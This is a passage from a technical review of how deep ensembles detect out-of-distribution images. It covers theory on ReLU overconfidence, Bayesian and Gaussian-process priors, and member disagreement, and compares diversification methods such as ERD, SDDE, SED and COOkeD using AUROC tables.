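Kim and colleagues offer a different explanation. In their account, the ensemble detects more near-OOD images because it gives familiar images higher confidence, not because it gives near-OOD images lower confidence. This can't be literally true when an ensemble averages probabilities, because for every image

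$$\max_k \bar p_k \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_{mk}$$

The ensemble's top probability is never higher than the mean of its members' top probabilities, and the two are equal when all members choose the same class. Averaging therefore lowers confidence less on familiar images, where members usually agree, than on near-OOD images. The confidence gap between familiar and near-OOD images can widen even if confidence on the near-OOD images falls only slightly.

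### Limits of the link with accuracy

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation partly through calibration. With unlimited training data, the usual loss would produce a perfectly calibrated classifier, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence would be correct 80% of the time. They argue that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, which should make low confidence a better sign of a new class. But calibration is defined only on images of known classes. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on CIFAR-10 and still label every wolf "dog" with a probability of 0.99.

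Their own experiments show that the same gain in accuracy can bring very different gains in detection. They trained networks on 20 Tiny ImageNet classes, with the other 180 as new classes, and improved the training step by step:

| Change to the training | Added accuracy (points) | Added AUROC (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 epochs instead of 100, with a better learning-rate schedule | 13.4 | 5.2 |
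| Stronger data augmentation | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Label smoothing | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Ensemble of five | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Label smoothing, which trains a network to leave some probability for the other classes, raised accuracy less than stronger augmentation did but raised AUROC more than twice as much. It must therefore have improved detection in some way besides raising accuracy. The ensemble's gain was small, and its members trained on random resamples of the data, so it was not a deep ensemble in the usual sense.

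The relationship between accuracy and detection can disappear when networks differ mainly in how they were trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares many training methods and reports a rank correlation of only 0.04 between the two, averaged over all the detectors it tests. Detection first improves with accuracy and then declines, which a single correlation does not show. According to the paper's supplement, adversarially trained networks account for most of the rising part. Such networks are unusual, but the decline at higher accuracy is a reason not to choose a detector's network by accuracy alone.

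Pretraining data also affects how well a network detects new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* compared 54 ImageNet networks and found a nearly linear relationship between accuracy and the AUROC of MSP up to an accuracy of about 75%. Above that, networks with similar accuracy differed more in how well they detected ImageNet-OOD, and those pretrained on ImageNet-21K did much better than the others. ImageNet-21K contains the classes in ImageNet-OOD, so those networks had already learned features of the "new" classes. An ordinary deep ensemble lacks this advantage because its members train only on the known classes.

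## When ensembles become uncertain far from the training data

New classes close to the training classes are hard to detect because the two share features. Inputs that look nothing like the training images share fewer features, and ensembles detect many of them, but mostly for a reason other than disagreement among members. The popular argument that members will disagree about such inputs depends on assumptions that often fail for neural networks.

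### The argument in one dimension

Every ensemble member is trained to fit the training images, so the members make similar predictions for those images and others like them. Training does not make them agree on other inputs, so their predictions should differ more as inputs move away from the training data. Xia and Bouganis note that people usually demonstrate this intuition on low-dimensional toy data.

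A regression problem with one input shows its appeal. Suppose the training points are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and two members learn these functions:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = x + 0.1\,(x^3 - x)$$

Both functions pass through all three points, and between −1 and 1 they differ by less than 0.04. They differ by 0.6 at x = 2, by 2.4 at x = 3 and by 99 at x = 10.

But another function fits the same points equally well:

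$$f_C(x) = x + 0.1 \sin(\pi x)$$

It never differs from f_A by more than 0.1, and the two agree exactly at every whole number. An ensemble of A and C would be as certain at x = 10 as at the training points.

Whether ensemble members disagree far from the training data depends on which functions the training procedure tends to produce. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns networks for computer-aided engineering, concludes that users have to check by experiment whether the members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, because ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs.

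### What a prior over functions must supply

Bayesian methods make this dependence explicit. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over the functions the model could represent, and shift probability towards the functions that fit the training data. The uncertainty at an input is the spread of the outputs that the remaining plausible functions give there.

*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives an example in which this spread doesn't help identify unfamiliar inputs. In the example, a model can represent only two functions, which differ everywhere. Once the data rule out one of them, no uncertainty remains at any input, familiar or not.

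They then study Gaussian processes, for which the Bayesian calculation is exact in regression. With suitable priors, Bayesian neural networks become Gaussian processes as their layers grow infinitely wide. A kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together under the prior. The common RBF kernel depends only on the distance between the inputs:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

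With one noise-free training point and ℓ = 1, the variance at distance r from that point is 1 − exp(−r²). It is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2, then levels off at 1. This matches the usual argument's prediction, except that very distant inputs are no more uncertain than moderately distant ones.

For any kernel, the variance at a new input x* has the form

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i),$$

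where the x_i are the training inputs and the weights β_i depend on the data and on x*. With the RBF kernel, the first term is constant and the sum resembles an estimate of how densely the training inputs lie around x*. The variance is then roughly a constant minus the data density.

This interpretation fails for the kernel of an infinitely wide network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first term changes with the input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no relation between the kernel and a distance.

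Ensemble members can agree even far from the training data. In a ReLU network without bias terms, for example, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by exactly ten. If members of this kind give the same output at a training input x, they also give the same output at 10x and 1,000x, which may look nothing like the training data.

D'Angelo and Henning compared the uncertainty of several infinitely wide networks on points from two clusters in a plane. With an RBF kernel, the uncertainty followed the outline of the clusters, and a network with cosine activations behaved similarly. A ReLU network's uncertainty matched the data less well. Networks of ordinary width behaved much like the infinite ones when their weights were sampled by an accurate but slow method.

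They also tested an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of MNIST digits. They compared the digit from its own two classes that it was least certain about with the picture of clothing it was most certain about, and it was much less certain about the digit. This shows that the uncertainties for the two groups overlap, but not how often.

A prior that improves predictions can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. On data with a repeating pattern, a periodic kernel had a mean squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel, although the errors varied considerably between runs. Outside the training range, the RBF kernel's uncertainty rose but the periodic kernel's did not, because the periodic kernel encodes a pattern that continues everywhere.

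These experiments used Bayesian inference rather than deep ensembles. In an ensemble, the network design, starting weights and training procedure act as the prior. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an exact formula for this effect when the members fit their training data perfectly.

The simplest case is a linear model, f(x) = w · x, whose starting weights are random with variance α². Gradient descent changes w only in directions that the training inputs cover. In all other directions each member keeps its random starting weights, so the variance between members is

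$$\alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2,$$

where Px is the part of x that lies outside the directions of the training inputs. If all the training inputs lie on the first axis, the members agree exactly at (100, 0), however far that is from the data. At (0, 3) their variance is 9α².

Disagreement grows with distance in this model, but only in directions that the training data don't cover. Its size also depends on α, which the experimenter chooses. Doubling α quadruples every variance but doesn't change how the inputs rank by variance, so it wouldn't affect the AUROC of a detector that uses the variance as its score.

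### ReLU classifiers along a ray

In classification, the softmax can turn large logits into near-certainty. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying an input by a large enough number makes a ReLU classifier nearly certain of its prediction.

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the same units are active and every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line that leaves a region never re-enters it. As α grows, the point αx can therefore cross only finitely many boundaries before it stays in one region for good. From then on, the logit of class k is

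$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The differences between logits grow in proportion to α. If class k has the largest slope v_k · x, its probability is

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j) \cdot x \,+\, a_j - a_k}}$$

and tends to 1. The theorem covers networks with convolutions, pooling and residual connections. It requires that no two classes have the same v_k in a region, and it then holds for almost every direction x. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit.

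Hein and colleagues prove that a different kind of classifier, a network of RBF units that respond only near a stored point, gives every class nearly the same probability far from the training data.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) extends the analysis to ensembles. It lets one feature grow while the others stay fixed, as might happen with an extreme measurement in a patient's record. The theorem requires that every feature affect every logit in the region where each member ends up. The maximum softmax probability, the variance between members, the ensemble entropy and the mutual information (MI) then all converge to fixed values.

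For example, suppose an ensemble has two members, A and B, that classify an input x. Let d be the logit of class 1 minus the logit of class 2, so that class 1 has probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The training data lie between −1 and 1, where both members have d = 2x. Outside this range, member A still has d = 2x, but member B has d = 1 + x above 1 and d = −3 − x below −1.

| x | Class 1, member A | Class 1, member B | Ensemble entropy | MI |
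|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −3 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| −10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The outcomes on both sides satisfy the theorem. On the right, both members' probabilities for class 1 approach 1, and the ensemble is more confident at x = 10 than at the edge of the training data. On the left, one member's probability for class 1 approaches 1 and the other's approaches 0, so MI approaches its maximum for two members.

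Far along such a line, each member's entropy approaches zero, so disagreement between members is the only uncertainty left, and the ensemble entropy and MI become equal. With five members and two classes, both tend to 0 if all five choose the same class, to 0.50 if they split four to one, and to 0.67 if they split three to two.

The theorem therefore proves only that the uncertainty of ensembles stops changing on far inputs, possibly at a high value, not that ensembles fail there. Ulmer and Cinà say that the relation between this value and the diversity of the members still needs study.

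In their experiments on two interlocking crescents of points, the variance between members of an ordinary ensemble barely changed across large open regions. This happened less in an ensemble trained to encourage differences between its members. The exceptions to the theorem mostly lay along the boundaries between classes, which can extend far beyond the data.

### Why images behave differently

Hein and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so an image can't be scaled without limit. To measure how much scaling was needed, they multiplied images of random noise until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers.

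After they clipped the scaled images back to the valid pixel range, at least 98.7% still received more than 95% confidence. At the median scaling factor for CIFAR-10, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to their maximum, so the images are mostly white. Limits on pixel values therefore don't rule out confident errors, although this experiment searched for inputs that would produce them.

Ordinary far-OOD images cause less extreme behaviour. These are the average top probabilities that single networks gave to several kinds of image:

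| Average top probability (%), Hein and colleagues | Familiar test images | Related classes | Far dataset | Smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 99.1 | 82.1 (letters) | 49.2 (grey CIFAR-10) | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 94.9 | 76.4 (CIFAR-100) | 80.0 (house numbers) | 82.5 |
| CIFAR-100 network | 75.1 | 56.0 (CIFAR-10) | 57.0 (house numbers) | 61.4 |

The networks were less confident on every set of unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so they hadn't reached the limit that the theorem describes. Confidence fell clearly with distance only for the MNIST networks. The CIFAR networks were slightly more confident about noise than about related classes.

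Confidence is probably lower because an unfamiliar texture or scene activates few of the features that support any one class. The logits then lie close together, and every member spreads its probability over several classes. The ensemble can detect such an image even if its members don't disagree much.

Suppose three members give a far image the logits (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and all give a familiar image (6, 0, 0). On the far image, each member picks a different top class, with a probability of only 58%. The ensemble entropy is 1.10 nats, of which only 0.12 is MI. On the familiar image, the ensemble entropy is 0.03 nats. The members' average entropy, 0.98 nats on the far image and 0.03 on the familiar one, is enough to separate the two easily.

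This matches the results of Xia and Bouganis, in which the members' average entropy was a much better score than mutual information (MI), which measures their disagreement, on most far out-of-distribution datasets. The opposite happens for inputs far along a ray, where each member's entropy goes to zero and only the disagreement between members remains.

Training can change a network's behaviour on far inputs without helping on near ones. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence to noise, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the top probability rose from 85.0% to 98.1% on house numbers and from 82.7% to 100% on noise, but it barely changed on CIFAR-100, going from 85.6% to 85.2%. Networks trained this way still became overconfident when noise was scaled far enough, but the median scaling factor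 required rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

A later reply, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), adds an extra class to the classifier's softmax. It proves that in ReLU networks this class comes to dominate the original ones as an input moves far enough from the training data. The proof concerns single networks and distant inputs, so it doesn't show that the extra class would detect inputs from a new class close to the training data.

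### Disagreement in larger networks

Even when members disagree, how much they disagree can depend on the size of the networks. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied models that have more features than training examples, so they can fit every example exactly. Their models compute D random features of the input and train only the weights of the last layer. This allows exact analysis, although real networks also learn their features.

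They prove that the average of infinitely many such models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, under mild conditions and without regularisation. The variance between members therefore has a specific meaning:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f_D(x)] = \mathbb{E}\left[(f_D(x) - f_\infty(x))^2\right]$$

Here f_D is a member with D features, and f_∞ is the infinitely wide model. The variance measures how much we would expect a member's prediction to change if the model became much larger.

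This can still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. If the random features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance equals

$$\sigma^2(x) \times \frac{C}{D - N - 1},$$

where σ²(x) is the variance of the corresponding Gaussian process, N is the number of training examples, and C doesn't depend on the new input x. With six training examples, increasing D from 200 to 2,000 makes the variance about ten times smaller at every input. The order of the inputs, and so the AUROC, stays the same.

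ReLU features don't follow that distribution. In a one-dimensional experiment with six training points and 200 ReLU features, Dern and colleagues found that the ensemble variance and the Gaussian process variance differed substantially across the input range. They conclude that the ensemble variance generally has no standard interpretation as uncertainty. It could still be higher on far inputs, but this finding removes the theoretical reason to expect that.

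*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) offers a more favourable interpretation. It divides a trained network's uncertainty into a part caused by the choice of training data and a part caused by randomness in training. Ensembles capture only the second part, which appeared to be the larger in the paper's experiments. This justifies reading disagreement as variation between training runs, but it leaves open whether that variation increases far from the data.

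Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a wide network acts partly like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. Different wide networks would then resemble each other for the same reason that the averages of large groups do. The effect is easiest to see when one treats whole ensembles as members of a larger ensemble:

$$\text{MI of all networks} = \text{MI between groups} + \text{average MI within groups}$$

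As the groups grow, their averaged predictions become more alike and the MI between groups tends to zero. The individual networks may disagree as much as before, but averaging within each group hides this disagreement.

Kirsch first showed this on a regression problem with four noisy points from a sine curve. Ten groups of networks disagreed less as the group size rose from 1 to 64, including far from the training points.

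Kirsch then trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10 and divided them into groups of increasing size, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. On images of house numbers, the MI between groups fell as the groups grew, and the AUROC slowly declined. Part of the fall in MI is probably due to having fewer groups, since the maximum possible MI is 3.18 nats for 24 groups but only 0.69 for two.

Tests of wider networks avoid this problem because the number of ensemble members stays the same. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks with increasingly wide layers on MNIST and used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, as the OOD data.

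| Width | AUROC of MI (%) | AUROC of entropy (%) | OOD minus familiar, mean MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4 | 83.3 | 0.188 |
| 4 times | 84.0 | 84.5 | 0.169 |
| 8 times | 84.2 | 84.7 | 0.144 |
| 32 times | 84.7 | 85.1 | 0.099 |
| 128 times | 84.8 | 85.1 | 0.100 |

The gap in mean MI between OOD and familiar images nearly halved, but the AUROC rose by more than two points, meaning that MI became slightly better at ranking OOD images above familiar ones. A threshold chosen for the narrow networks might still fail on the wide ones, because MI fell on both OOD and familiar images.

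Kirsch also recovered much of the lost disagreement by selecting ten different sets of weights from a single wide network, but the resulting ensemble's entropy was worse at detecting OOD images than the original network's entropy.

Larger failures are possible on harder data. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, varying network width and the number of training images. Ensembles of wide networks trained on few images had low MI, although Fellaji and Pennerath had expected these networks to disagree most because they can fit the data in many ways.

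On average, MI was lower for house numbers than for familiar images when wide networks were trained on little data and when narrow networks were trained on a lot. In both cases, detection was worse than guessing. MI worked well for wide networks trained on plenty of data, which is closer to the usual benchmark setting. The study shows that disagreement can fail badly, but not that large networks always make it useless.

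The problem also appears in graph neural networks. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensemble members disagreed very little at standard network sizes. They computed nearly the same function despite having different weights. As with Kirsch's wide networks, small disagreements could still rank inputs usefully.

### What feature distances can add

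Detectors that use features can still notice a far input when every member is confident about the same class. Consider again an input αx moving along a ray. Once it stays in one region, its penultimate features are αg + c for some fixed vectors g and c. If g isn't zero, the squared Mahalanobis distance from every class grows roughly as

$$\alpha^2\, g^\top \Sigma^{-1} g,$$

where Σ is the covariance of the features within the training classes. The distance keeps increasing, while the softmax probabilities settle at fixed values. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance would eventually flag the input as unfamiliar, whatever class the members predicted.

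On the same ray, the energy can fall without limit if the largest logit keeps growing, which makes the input look more and more familiar. ReAct avoids this by capping each feature, which bounds the logits. A detector that treats long feature vectors as familiar fails completely. Mahalanobis++ and the nearest-neighbour detector divide the features by their length, so their scores also settle at fixed values, which are high only if the direction of g is unusual among the training images.

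Real far-OOD images have bounded features, so direction matters more than this example suggests. In *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, Lee and Kang (2026) found that far-OOD images tend to differ from the nearest class along directions in which the images of that class vary little. The Mahalanobis distance gives such directions extra weight.

They also estimated how many directions the displacement covers. For CIFAR-100, the effective number was 36.5 for familiar images, 54.2 for near-OOD images and 76.2 for textures. The number doesn't always increase from near to far. For ImageNet, it was 53.0 for NINCO, a near set, and 47.1 for iNaturalist, a far one. Their features came from a network trained without class labels, so the numbers may differ for the classifiers in an ensemble.

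Feature-based detectors can also miss far inputs, such as blank images. But several of them beat the ensemble's top averaged probability on the far sets for CIFAR-100, possibly because they are sensitive to unusual features. A texture can activate an unusual combination of features and still produce ordinary logits. Each member of a standard ensemble reduces its features to class probabilities before averaging, so the average can't recover the information that the features were unusual.

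## Whether different members improve detection

Standard deep ensemble training does not reward members for disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs, and on most far out-of-distribution sets their disagreement detected outliers less well than a single network's entropy. Researchers have therefore tried to make members differ, by training them to disagree about chosen images or by combining different kinds of model. Others train every member on example outliers. These methods often raise the AUROC, but most also change the training data, the score or the features, and any of these could explain the improvement.

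### Disagreement about unlabelled images

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, consider a hospital that classifies X-rays during the week and looks for new diseases at the end of it. By then it has a batch of unlabelled X-rays, some of which may show a disease that the classifier never learned. Their method, ERD (ensembles with regularised disagreement), uses the batch to make members disagree about the new class only:

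1. Train one classifier on the labelled images.
2. Make a copy of it for each member, and choose a different known class for each copy.
3. Give every image in the batch that class as its label, whatever the image shows.
4. Fine-tune each copy on the labelled images and the relabelled batch together.
5. Stop when accuracy on a separate set of familiar images is highest.

Suppose the known classes are cats, dogs and trucks, the batch also contains frogs, and one member is trained to label everything in the batch a truck. It learns this label late for dogs, because thousands of labelled dog pictures contradict it, and early for frogs, because no labelled pictures do. If training stops in between, the members agree about dogs but give frogs different labels. With longer training, they would start to disagree about dogs too.

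Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network, if the images form well-separated clusters and few images in each cluster have a wrong label. Their score is the total variation distance between two members' probabilities, averaged over all pairs of members:

$$\rho(p_i, p_j) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_{ik} - p_{jk}|$$

It is 0 when two members give identical probabilities and 1 when they put all their probability on different classes.

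The experiments compared three ERD members with a standard ensemble of five, using ResNet-20 networks for both. The table also includes a single network trained to separate the labelled training images from the unlabelled batch. This network uses the same extra data as ERD but no ensemble.

| AUROC (%), Țifrea and colleagues | Standard ensemble | Labelled-or-batch network | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|
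| House numbers: digits 0–4 known, 5–9 new (near) | 92 | 81 | 95 |
| CIFAR-10: five classes known, five new (near) | 80 | 85 | 89 |
| CIFAR-100: 50 classes known, 50 new (near) | 78 | 66 | 81 |
| House numbers known, CIFAR-10 new (far) | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 known, house numbers new (far) | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 known, house numbers new (far) | 84 | 100 | 100 |

On the far sets, the single network did as well as ERD, so access to the batch is enough to explain those gains. On the near sets, ERD beat the single network by 4 to 15 points and the standard ensemble by 3 to 9. Training for disagreement therefore seems to help with near classes beyond what the extra images alone provide.

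The method is still limited on near classes. In the CIFAR-10 test, the members learned the arbitrary labels slowly because the new images resembled the labelled ones. Fine-tuning stopped after about eight epochs, before the members had learned the arbitrary labels for all the new images, so they still agreed about some of those images.

The choice of score matters as much as the training. For five ERD members trained on CIFAR-100, the pairwise distance separated house numbers from CIFAR-100 images perfectly, but ensemble entropy had an AUROC of only 36%. Entropy can be higher for a familiar image than for an unfamiliar one. If five members are each certain of a different class for an unfamiliar image, the ensemble entropy is log 5, or 1.61 nats. If all five spread their probability evenly over the same six classes for a familiar image, the entropy is 1.79 nats. The pairwise distance is 1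 for the unfamiliar image and 0 for the familiar one. For standard ensembles, the pairwise distance did slightly worse than entropy, averaging 86% against 87% over the six tests.

The main drawback of ERD is that it depends on the batch. Half of the batch's images were OOD, and they came from the same classes as the OOD test images. This suits the hospital, which wants to find more cases of a disease already present in the batch, but a standard ensemble has to detect new classes without any such images. Țifrea and colleagues also tested on corrupted pictures of the new classes, and ERD kept most of its advantage. They did not change which classes were new, so the experiment doesn't show whether ERD would detect a class missing from the batch.

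With a batch of only 1,000 images, ERD's AUROC on the CIFAR-10 classes fell from 93% to 87% (with five members), still well above the standard ensemble. The method can't flag the first case of a new disease as it arrives, because it needs several examples and a few minutes of fine-tuning. Across a medical benchmark with near, far and corrupted images, ERD averaged 91%, compared with 85% for the best earlier method, but on one collection of chest X-rays with unseen diseases it scored 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

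### Separating the image regions that members use

Dereka and colleagues try to make members differ without using extra images. Their method, saliency-diversified deep ensembles (SDDE), encourages each member to rely on a different part of the image. This could help detect a near input that shares only some of its parts with a known class.

The method needs a saliency map, which shows how much each region of an image contributes to a class's logit. It uses GradCAM, which starts from a layer's feature maps M^c. Each of these is a grid showing where one pattern occurs in the image. The weight α_c is the average gradient of the correct class's logit with respect to the values in map c. The saliency map is then

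$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_c \alpha_c M^c\right)$$

All five members train together. For each training image, SDDE computes a saliency map for each member and the average pairwise cosine similarity of the maps. It adds this similarity, multiplied by a small constant, to the usual classification loss. The similarity between two members' maps is 1 if both rely on a dog's head in the same way, and 0 if one relies on the head and the other on the tail, because the maps don't overlap.

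SDDE scored higher than the standard ensemble on every benchmark. But it used the largest averaged logit as its score, which also improves the standard ensemble's results:

| AUROC (%), near / far | Standard, probabilities | Standard, logits | SDDE, logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.45 / 98.34 | 93.45 / 99.33 | 96.56 / 99.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.07 / 93.55 | 91.66 / 94.36 | 92.06 / 94.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.55 / 80.61 | 83.36 / 82.03 | 83.65 / 82.39 |
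| ImageNet-1K | 75.02 / 82.72 | 75.21 / 85.80 | 75.26 / 85.98 |

On CIFAR and ImageNet, the switch to logits accounts for 60% to 94% of each gain. Separating the image regions adds at most 0.4 points, which is about as much as results vary between training runs. The largest improvement, 3.3 points on the ImageNet far sets, comes almost entirely from the score. SDDE adds much only on the near sets for handwritten digits, where it adds about three points.

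The effect was small partly because using different regions hardly changed the members' predictions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between members was 58.9% without SDDE and 59.3% with it. On CIFAR-100, SDDE lowered the correlation only from 62.9% to 61.4%.

Dereka and colleagues also tested methods that change the members' outputs or features more directly, and found that greater diversity did not reliably improve detection. DICE, which reduces the dependence between members' features, lowered the correlation on both CIFAR datasets. With the logit score, it beat the standard ensemble by 1.4 points on the far sets for CIFAR-100 but trailed it by 1.2 on the near sets for CIFAR-10. ADP makes members spread their probability differently over the wrong classes. On ImageNet, it cut the correlation from 94% to 81% but raised the average member's error rate from 25% to 35%. The near-OOD score rose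 by 0.6 points and the far-OOD score fell by 1.8.

### Disagreement on hard and blurred training images

Instead of changing where members look for evidence, training can encourage them to disagree about selected familiar images. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, select the images that the ensemble finds hard. Their method (SED) adds a disagreement loss for a randomly chosen pair of members, m and l. If ŷ is the top class of member m, the loss is

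$$-\log\Big(p_m(\hat y)\,(1 - p_l(\hat y)) + p_l(\hat y)\,(1 - p_m(\hat y))\Big)$$

The loss is 1.71 if both members give the class a probability of 0.9, but 0.20 if one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1. SED weights this loss by the ensemble's classification loss on the image, divided by the square of the average loss in the current group of training images. Hard images therefore count most, and the weighted loss does little to encourage disagreement early in training, when every image is hard.

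Rubinstein and colleagues also propose a new measure of disagreement, the Predictive Diversity Score. It takes the highest probability that any member gives to each class and averages over the K classes:

$$\mathrm{PDS} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \max_m p_{mk}$$

When every member assigns probability 1 to a single class, K times this score is the number of different classes the members predict. With two members, K times the score is one plus the total variation distance between their predictions, so the score ranks images in the same order as ERD's score.

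In the ImageNet experiments, all five members shared the frozen layers of a pretrained transformer and differed only in the last two layers, which were the only ones trained. The standard members were therefore not a deep ensemble in the usual sense, which probably explains why five of them did no better than one network.

| AUROC (%), Rubinstein and colleagues | iNaturalist (far) | OpenImage-O (far) |
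|---|---|---|
| One network, top probability | 95.8 | 90.9 |
| Standard members, averaged top probability | 95.8 | 91.1 |
| Standard members, PDS | 59.2 | 58.9 |
| SED members, averaged top probability | 96.0 | 91.5 |
| SED members, PDS | 97.7 | 94.1 |

PDS was nearly useless for standard members but gave the best results after SED training. As with ERD, the score worked only when members had learned to disagree. The gain over a single network's top probability was two to three points, and there was no near-OOD test. Mutual information (MI) reached only 58.6% and 57.6% for SED members, which is hard to explain because MI should also rise when members confidently choose different classes.

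More members did not help either. With 50 members, PDS fell to 93.4% on iNaturalist and 87.8% on OpenImage-O. It is unclear how much accuracy was lost relative to the standard members, which reached 85.5%, because the paper reports the same detection scores with an accuracy of 82.9% in one table and 85.3% in others.

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, from August 2026, includes both near and far sets. It uses spiking networks, which pass brief pulses between units and can run on low-energy hardware, to classify satellite images into ten types of land. The method freezes a trained network and attaches five small output layers, called heads. Each head learns the correct classes from clean images. The method also randomly blurs about 30% of the training images. For these, the loss ignores the labels and rewards high mutual information (MI)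 between the heads.

Repeating this with three separately trained networks gives 15 heads. The table compares them with 15 heads that had ordinary training and with a standard ensemble of five complete networks, all scored by MI:

| AUROC of MI (%) | Transformer, near | Transformer, far | ResNet, near | ResNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five complete networks | 90.5 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 96.1 |
| Three networks, ordinary heads | 90.5 | 92.0 | 89.7 | 95.6 |
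| Three networks, disagreeing heads | 92.5 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 96.1 |

Compared with ordinary heads, the disagreement loss added 2.1 and 0.9 points on the near set and 2.5 and 0.5 on the far set, so it did not particularly favor either set. With the ResNet, three networks with disagreeing heads only matched the five complete networks. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the three networks also accepted more near-OOD images than the five did (39.5% against 31.2%). However, they need about 40% less computation.

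The 21 land types in the near set overlap in meaning with the ten known ones. Some images in the set may therefore show known types, so it is not a clean test of detecting new classes.

Disagreement explains only part of the gains. On UCM, another collection of aerial photographs, the disagreeing transformer heads scored 97.5% with ensemble entropy and 96.0% with MI, while the five complete networks scored 95.5% and 95.2%. The improvement was larger with entropy than with MI, so the training probably also made individual heads less certain about unfamiliar images.

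Training heads to disagree about blurred images could cause false alarms on blurred photographs of known types of land. The test images of known types were not blurred, so the results don't show how many false alarms to expect.

### Combining different kinds of model

Members can also differ because they learned from different data. *COOkeD* combines an ordinary classifier with two classifiers based on CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million images and their captions to give matching images and texts similar feature vectors. Building the ensemble takes four steps:

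1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Train a linear probe, a single layer that predicts the class from CLIP's frozen image features.
3. Build a zero-shot classifier, which compares an image's CLIP features with those of texts such as "a photo of a cat" and needs no labelled images.
4. Average the three sets of probabilities and compute their entropy or top probability.

The labelled training set is the only new data the user has to supply, but CLIP brings the effect of its much larger collection. These are results for the top probability, with a ResNet-18 as the ordinary classifier:

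| AUROC (%), near / far | Ordinary classifier | Linear probe | Zero-shot CLIP | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (NINCO / iNaturalist) | 77.7 / 87.1 | 76.9 / 89.1 | 75.1 / 88.5 | 82.2 / 93.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10 / house numbers) | 83.2 / 81.3 | 79.9 / 93.3 | 74.0 / 82.2 | 84.3 / 93.8 |
| Textures (new textures / MNIST) | 71.5 / 86.7 | 80.7 / 96.4 | 59.6 / 86.0 | 77.7 / 97.3 |
| Satellite images (new land types / MNIST) | 94.9 / 99.8 | 96.3 / 99.9 | 72.5 / 90.6 | 94.3 / 100.0 |

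On ImageNet, the three classifiers detected new classes about equally well, and their average beat the best of them by 4.6 points on near inputs and 3.9 points on far inputs. This is good evidence that different kinds of model make different detection errors, which averaging can reduce. The average was also more accurate than any one classifier, so part of the gain may come from recognising familiar images better.

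Averaging worked less well when one member was poor. Zero-shot CLIP could barely separate new textures from known ones, and on that near set the average scored three points below the linear probe. On new types of land, the average scored below both the probe and the ordinary classifier.

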